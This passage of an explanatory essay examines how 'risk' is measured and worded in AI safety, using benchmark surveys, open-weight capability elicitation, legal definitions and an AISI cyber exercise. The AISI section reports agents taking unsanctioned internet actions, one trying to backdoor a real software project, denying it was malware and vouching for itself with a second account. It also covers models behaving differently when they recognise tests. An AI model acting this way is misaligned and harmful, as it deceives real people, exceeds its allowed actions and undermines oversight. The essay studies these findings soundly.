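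OpenAI guarded against this slip when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. In the change log, OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence on whether the model recognises tests. The last point concerns the distribution, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in use.

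### Benchmark scores read as probabilities

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks for the two components of safety risk, probability and severity. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. For 14 of those, the developers justified the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. For the other 22, they relied on their own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

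The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of cases. By the same count, 170 test for known types of failure with triggers chosen in advance, and only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 specify which risks they leave out. These counts depend on how the researchers classified each benchmark, but a few doubtful cases could not explain the shortage of severity levels.

Yu and colleagues object that some developers call benchmark proportions "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour, and recommend terms such as "observed frequency" and "sample proportion" instead. The word "probability" can be correct if it refers to items drawn at random from the benchmark. If a model fails on 30% of the items, an item drawn this way has a 30% probability of making it fail. But a reader who forgets that the items come from the benchmark may take 30% as the probability of failure in general. Attack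 success rates can be misread in the same way, because they also describe cases that testers chose.

They also propose a way to bring a benchmark result closer to actual use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

One example uses the model Claude 3 Haiku and a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. In the conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hateful content 0.14%. The estimated frequency of unrefused requests is therefore about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hateful content. Unrefused requests for hateful content are about six times as frequent as those about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

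The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses those in the benchmark. It also has no term for severity, although Yu and colleagues describe the results as differences in "implied deployment risk". If an answer about self-harm did more than six times as much damage on average as a hateful one, self-harm would be the greater risk even though it is less frequent. Their other recommendations do cover severity, so the problem is loose wording rather than their overall approach. They also warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

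### "Worst-case risk" without a probability

"Worst-case risk" often refers to a maximum with no probability attached. An example is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which may remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the team trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" capability level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

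The loss here is a score on capability tests, and the distribution is the set of test tasks. The result is the average score on those tasks for the most capable version the team could produce. So "worst case" refers to elicitation, as in the previous section, and "maximum capability" would be a clearer name than "worst-case risk".

The team had a good reason to measure capability, because if the modified model gives attackers no help beyond what they already have, releasing it adds little risk, however many attackers there are. But this argument depends on an upper limit on what attackers could achieve, and one team's search gives only a lower limit. Someone with better data or a later training method might produce a more capable version, and OpenAI could not recall copies already downloaded.

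If a model helps attackers, the risk it adds depends on how many groups attempt an attack, how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and how much damage each attack does. Capability tests might help an analyst estimate the change in each group's chance of success, but not the other two quantities. For example, if 200 groups attempt an attack and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

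### Definitions in law and policy

The EU AI Act (2024) and the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in 2026, define risk much as Guide 51 does. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Those consequences may be good or bad, so NIST's "risk" can include an opportunity.

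Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed measure only how often a failure occurs in a test, which is neither component of these definitions. NIST acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

The AI Act also departs from its own definition of risk for general-purpose models. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, without requiring anyone to estimate a probability or severity first. As a claim about risk, this presumption would rest only on the fact that a very capable model could do harm on a large scale.

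A more charitable reading is that the threshold determines who must assess the risk. Providers can calculate the amount of computation before they know what a model can do, and they may present arguments against the classification. The possibility of harm is a reasonable ground for requiring an assessment, but it would be a mistake to cite the classification afterwards as evidence that the model is likely to cause harm.

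Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, keep the components of risk apart. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, and calculate the expected harm from an AI agent as

probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

where the blast radius is how far the harm spreads. Suppose an agent at a bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a faulty update that costs €50 per account and affects 20,000 accounts. The expected harm is €100 per update. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numerical values illustrative and describe fitting them to real data as an unsolved problem.

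They also distinguish the average from the tail. Suppose a bank runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day whether or not the agents share a fault. If they fail independently, the worst 1% of days average about 4.4 failures. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, the worst 1% of days have 100 failures each.

Their policy conclusion, that monitoring cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, is more open to doubt. One of their assumptions is that no review can stop an irreversible action, which may not be true of a bank that holds every large payment for an hour before releasing it.

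### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs with such actions as nine out of 43. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

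| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The 8% is an average loss, where each run with an unsanctioned action counts as 1, whether the agent registered an account or tried to spread malware. It supports the claim that such actions were not isolated in this exercise. It does not describe AI agents in general, because it depends on which models AISI chose and how many runs it gave each one. If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs and each model had kept its own rate, the average would have been 3.4%.

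The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, which they were not. AISI found that one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and that later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The token was for GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The one run with GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have gone differently without the other agent.

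A comparison between the two models is even less reliable. AISI does not present its figures as a comparison, and *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the report doesn't show that the models faced matching conditions. The article also warns against counting the 19 actions as 19 separate breaches, because most came from one agent pursuing one plan.

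That plan included the worst action. A Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a public software project was connected to the exercise, and spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer refused the code, which could otherwise have reached the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the software.

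This attack was the most severe result in 122 runs. One case is enough to show that a model can attempt a sustained deception of real people without instructions to do so, but it doesn't show how often this happens. More runs might have produced something worse.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. The agents were allowed to download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them what they could not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the intended limits. AISI uses such permissive settings to measure the most a model can do. The 21% figure is not an upper limit on Mythos 5's rate of misconduct, because the settings that bring out a model's abilities are not necessarily the ones that make it behave worst. It also isn't an estimate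 for ordinary users, who cannot get the model in this form.

The rate depends heavily on the conditions. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the original transcript. It began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The 83% is conditional on reaching that point. If one run in 43 reached it, attacks of this kind would occur in about 2% of runs.

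It is also unclear whether the agent believed its targets were real. If it attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, the test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These findings make it less reassuring that the agent may have thought its targets were simulated, though the experiments were themselves simulations.

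AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other settings, but concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". This is an argument from possibility, but it concludes only that people should investigate, and the evidence is enough for that. A claim that Mythos 5 poses a high risk to software projects would also need the rate in ordinary use and the number of runs. If the rate in use were 1,000 times lower than the 21% in the test, a million runs would still include about 200 with unsanctioned actions.

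### Risks, harms and the widening of "safety"

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but still called the episode a serious incident in its October follow-up (AISI, 2026). These findings are consistent because an act can be risky without causing harm, as when someone drives home drunk and arrives safely. AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that the risk was low.

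The amount of harm can also make one incident look more serious than another that carried a greater risk. OpenAI describes a separate test by the security company Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model broke into the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. The attack on the software project failed, but it could have reached many more people than this one.

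The opposite confusion is to list kinds of harm and call the list a risk assessment. A document that names discrimination, fraud and biological weapons as "risks of AI" identifies what could go wrong, which is the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Readers can't compare these risks without estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. Some of the harms, such as discrimination, have already occurred, and others may never happen.

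People also disagree about which effects count as harm. Anthropic says the actions in AISI's test "impacted real people and organizations", whereas AISI found no resulting harm. In one case, shown in a diagram that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, a suspicious member of the public ran the agent's malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. Whether that person suffered a small harm or none depends on the threshold for harm.

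*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that writers on AI have moved this threshold. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated and intentional aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It now also covers milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work.

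Fearnley and Habli start from a definition of safety close to Guide 51's, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. They find that "safety" in AI has since come to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They attribute much of the change to the technology, since older systems had less reach and could not hold personal conversations with millions of people. They see both benefits and drawbacks in the wider meaning and do not judge whether it is progress overall.

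In terms of the three questions, the loss function has changed. More outcomes now have a loss above zero, so the measured risk of a system can rise even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a company records 100 safety incidents in one year and 150 in the next, after it starts counting conversations that left users distressed. The increase is evidence of greater danger only if the count under the old definition also rose.

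The wider meaning also makes it harder to use one criterion for everything called "safety". Average losses suit mild harms that affect many people, because there are enough cases to count, but they are much less useful for extinction, which has no past cases. A single safety score that covers both therefore needs particularly careful answers to the first and third questions.

### Whether context makes the meaning clear

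Using "risk" in both senses is defensible in most statistics papers and much of machine learning, because specialists are rarely confused. They know which meaning to expect in a proof about empirical risk minimization and which in an aircraft certification document. Physicists also give technical meanings to everyday words such as "force" and "work", and do not have to invent new words.

The field is a weaker guide to what "risk" means in AI safety, where the same document may need to discuss both expected loss and safety risk. A team might train a model to minimize an expected loss, measure its attack success rate and then discuss whether its "risk" is acceptable. Even a reader who knows that "risk" means safety risk may not know whether a figure is an average over ordinary users or a maximum over attacks.

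A figure can also lose its context when people repeat it. Kumari's article did say that the 83% came from replays starting at one point in a transcript. Shortening this to "Mythos 5 attacks in 83% of runs" would leave that out, and 83% is four times the share of the model's original runs that contained any unsanctioned action.

A full account of the conditions doesn't guarantee agreement either. Willison knew that the agents had internet access and no cyber filters, and he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI had chosen those conditions but had not anticipated how far the agents would go or how serious their actions would be. They differed partly because they were using different distributions. Willison was judging how likely an attack was once the safeguards were off, while AISI had based its expectations on earlier models, for which it had considered internet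 access an acceptable risk.
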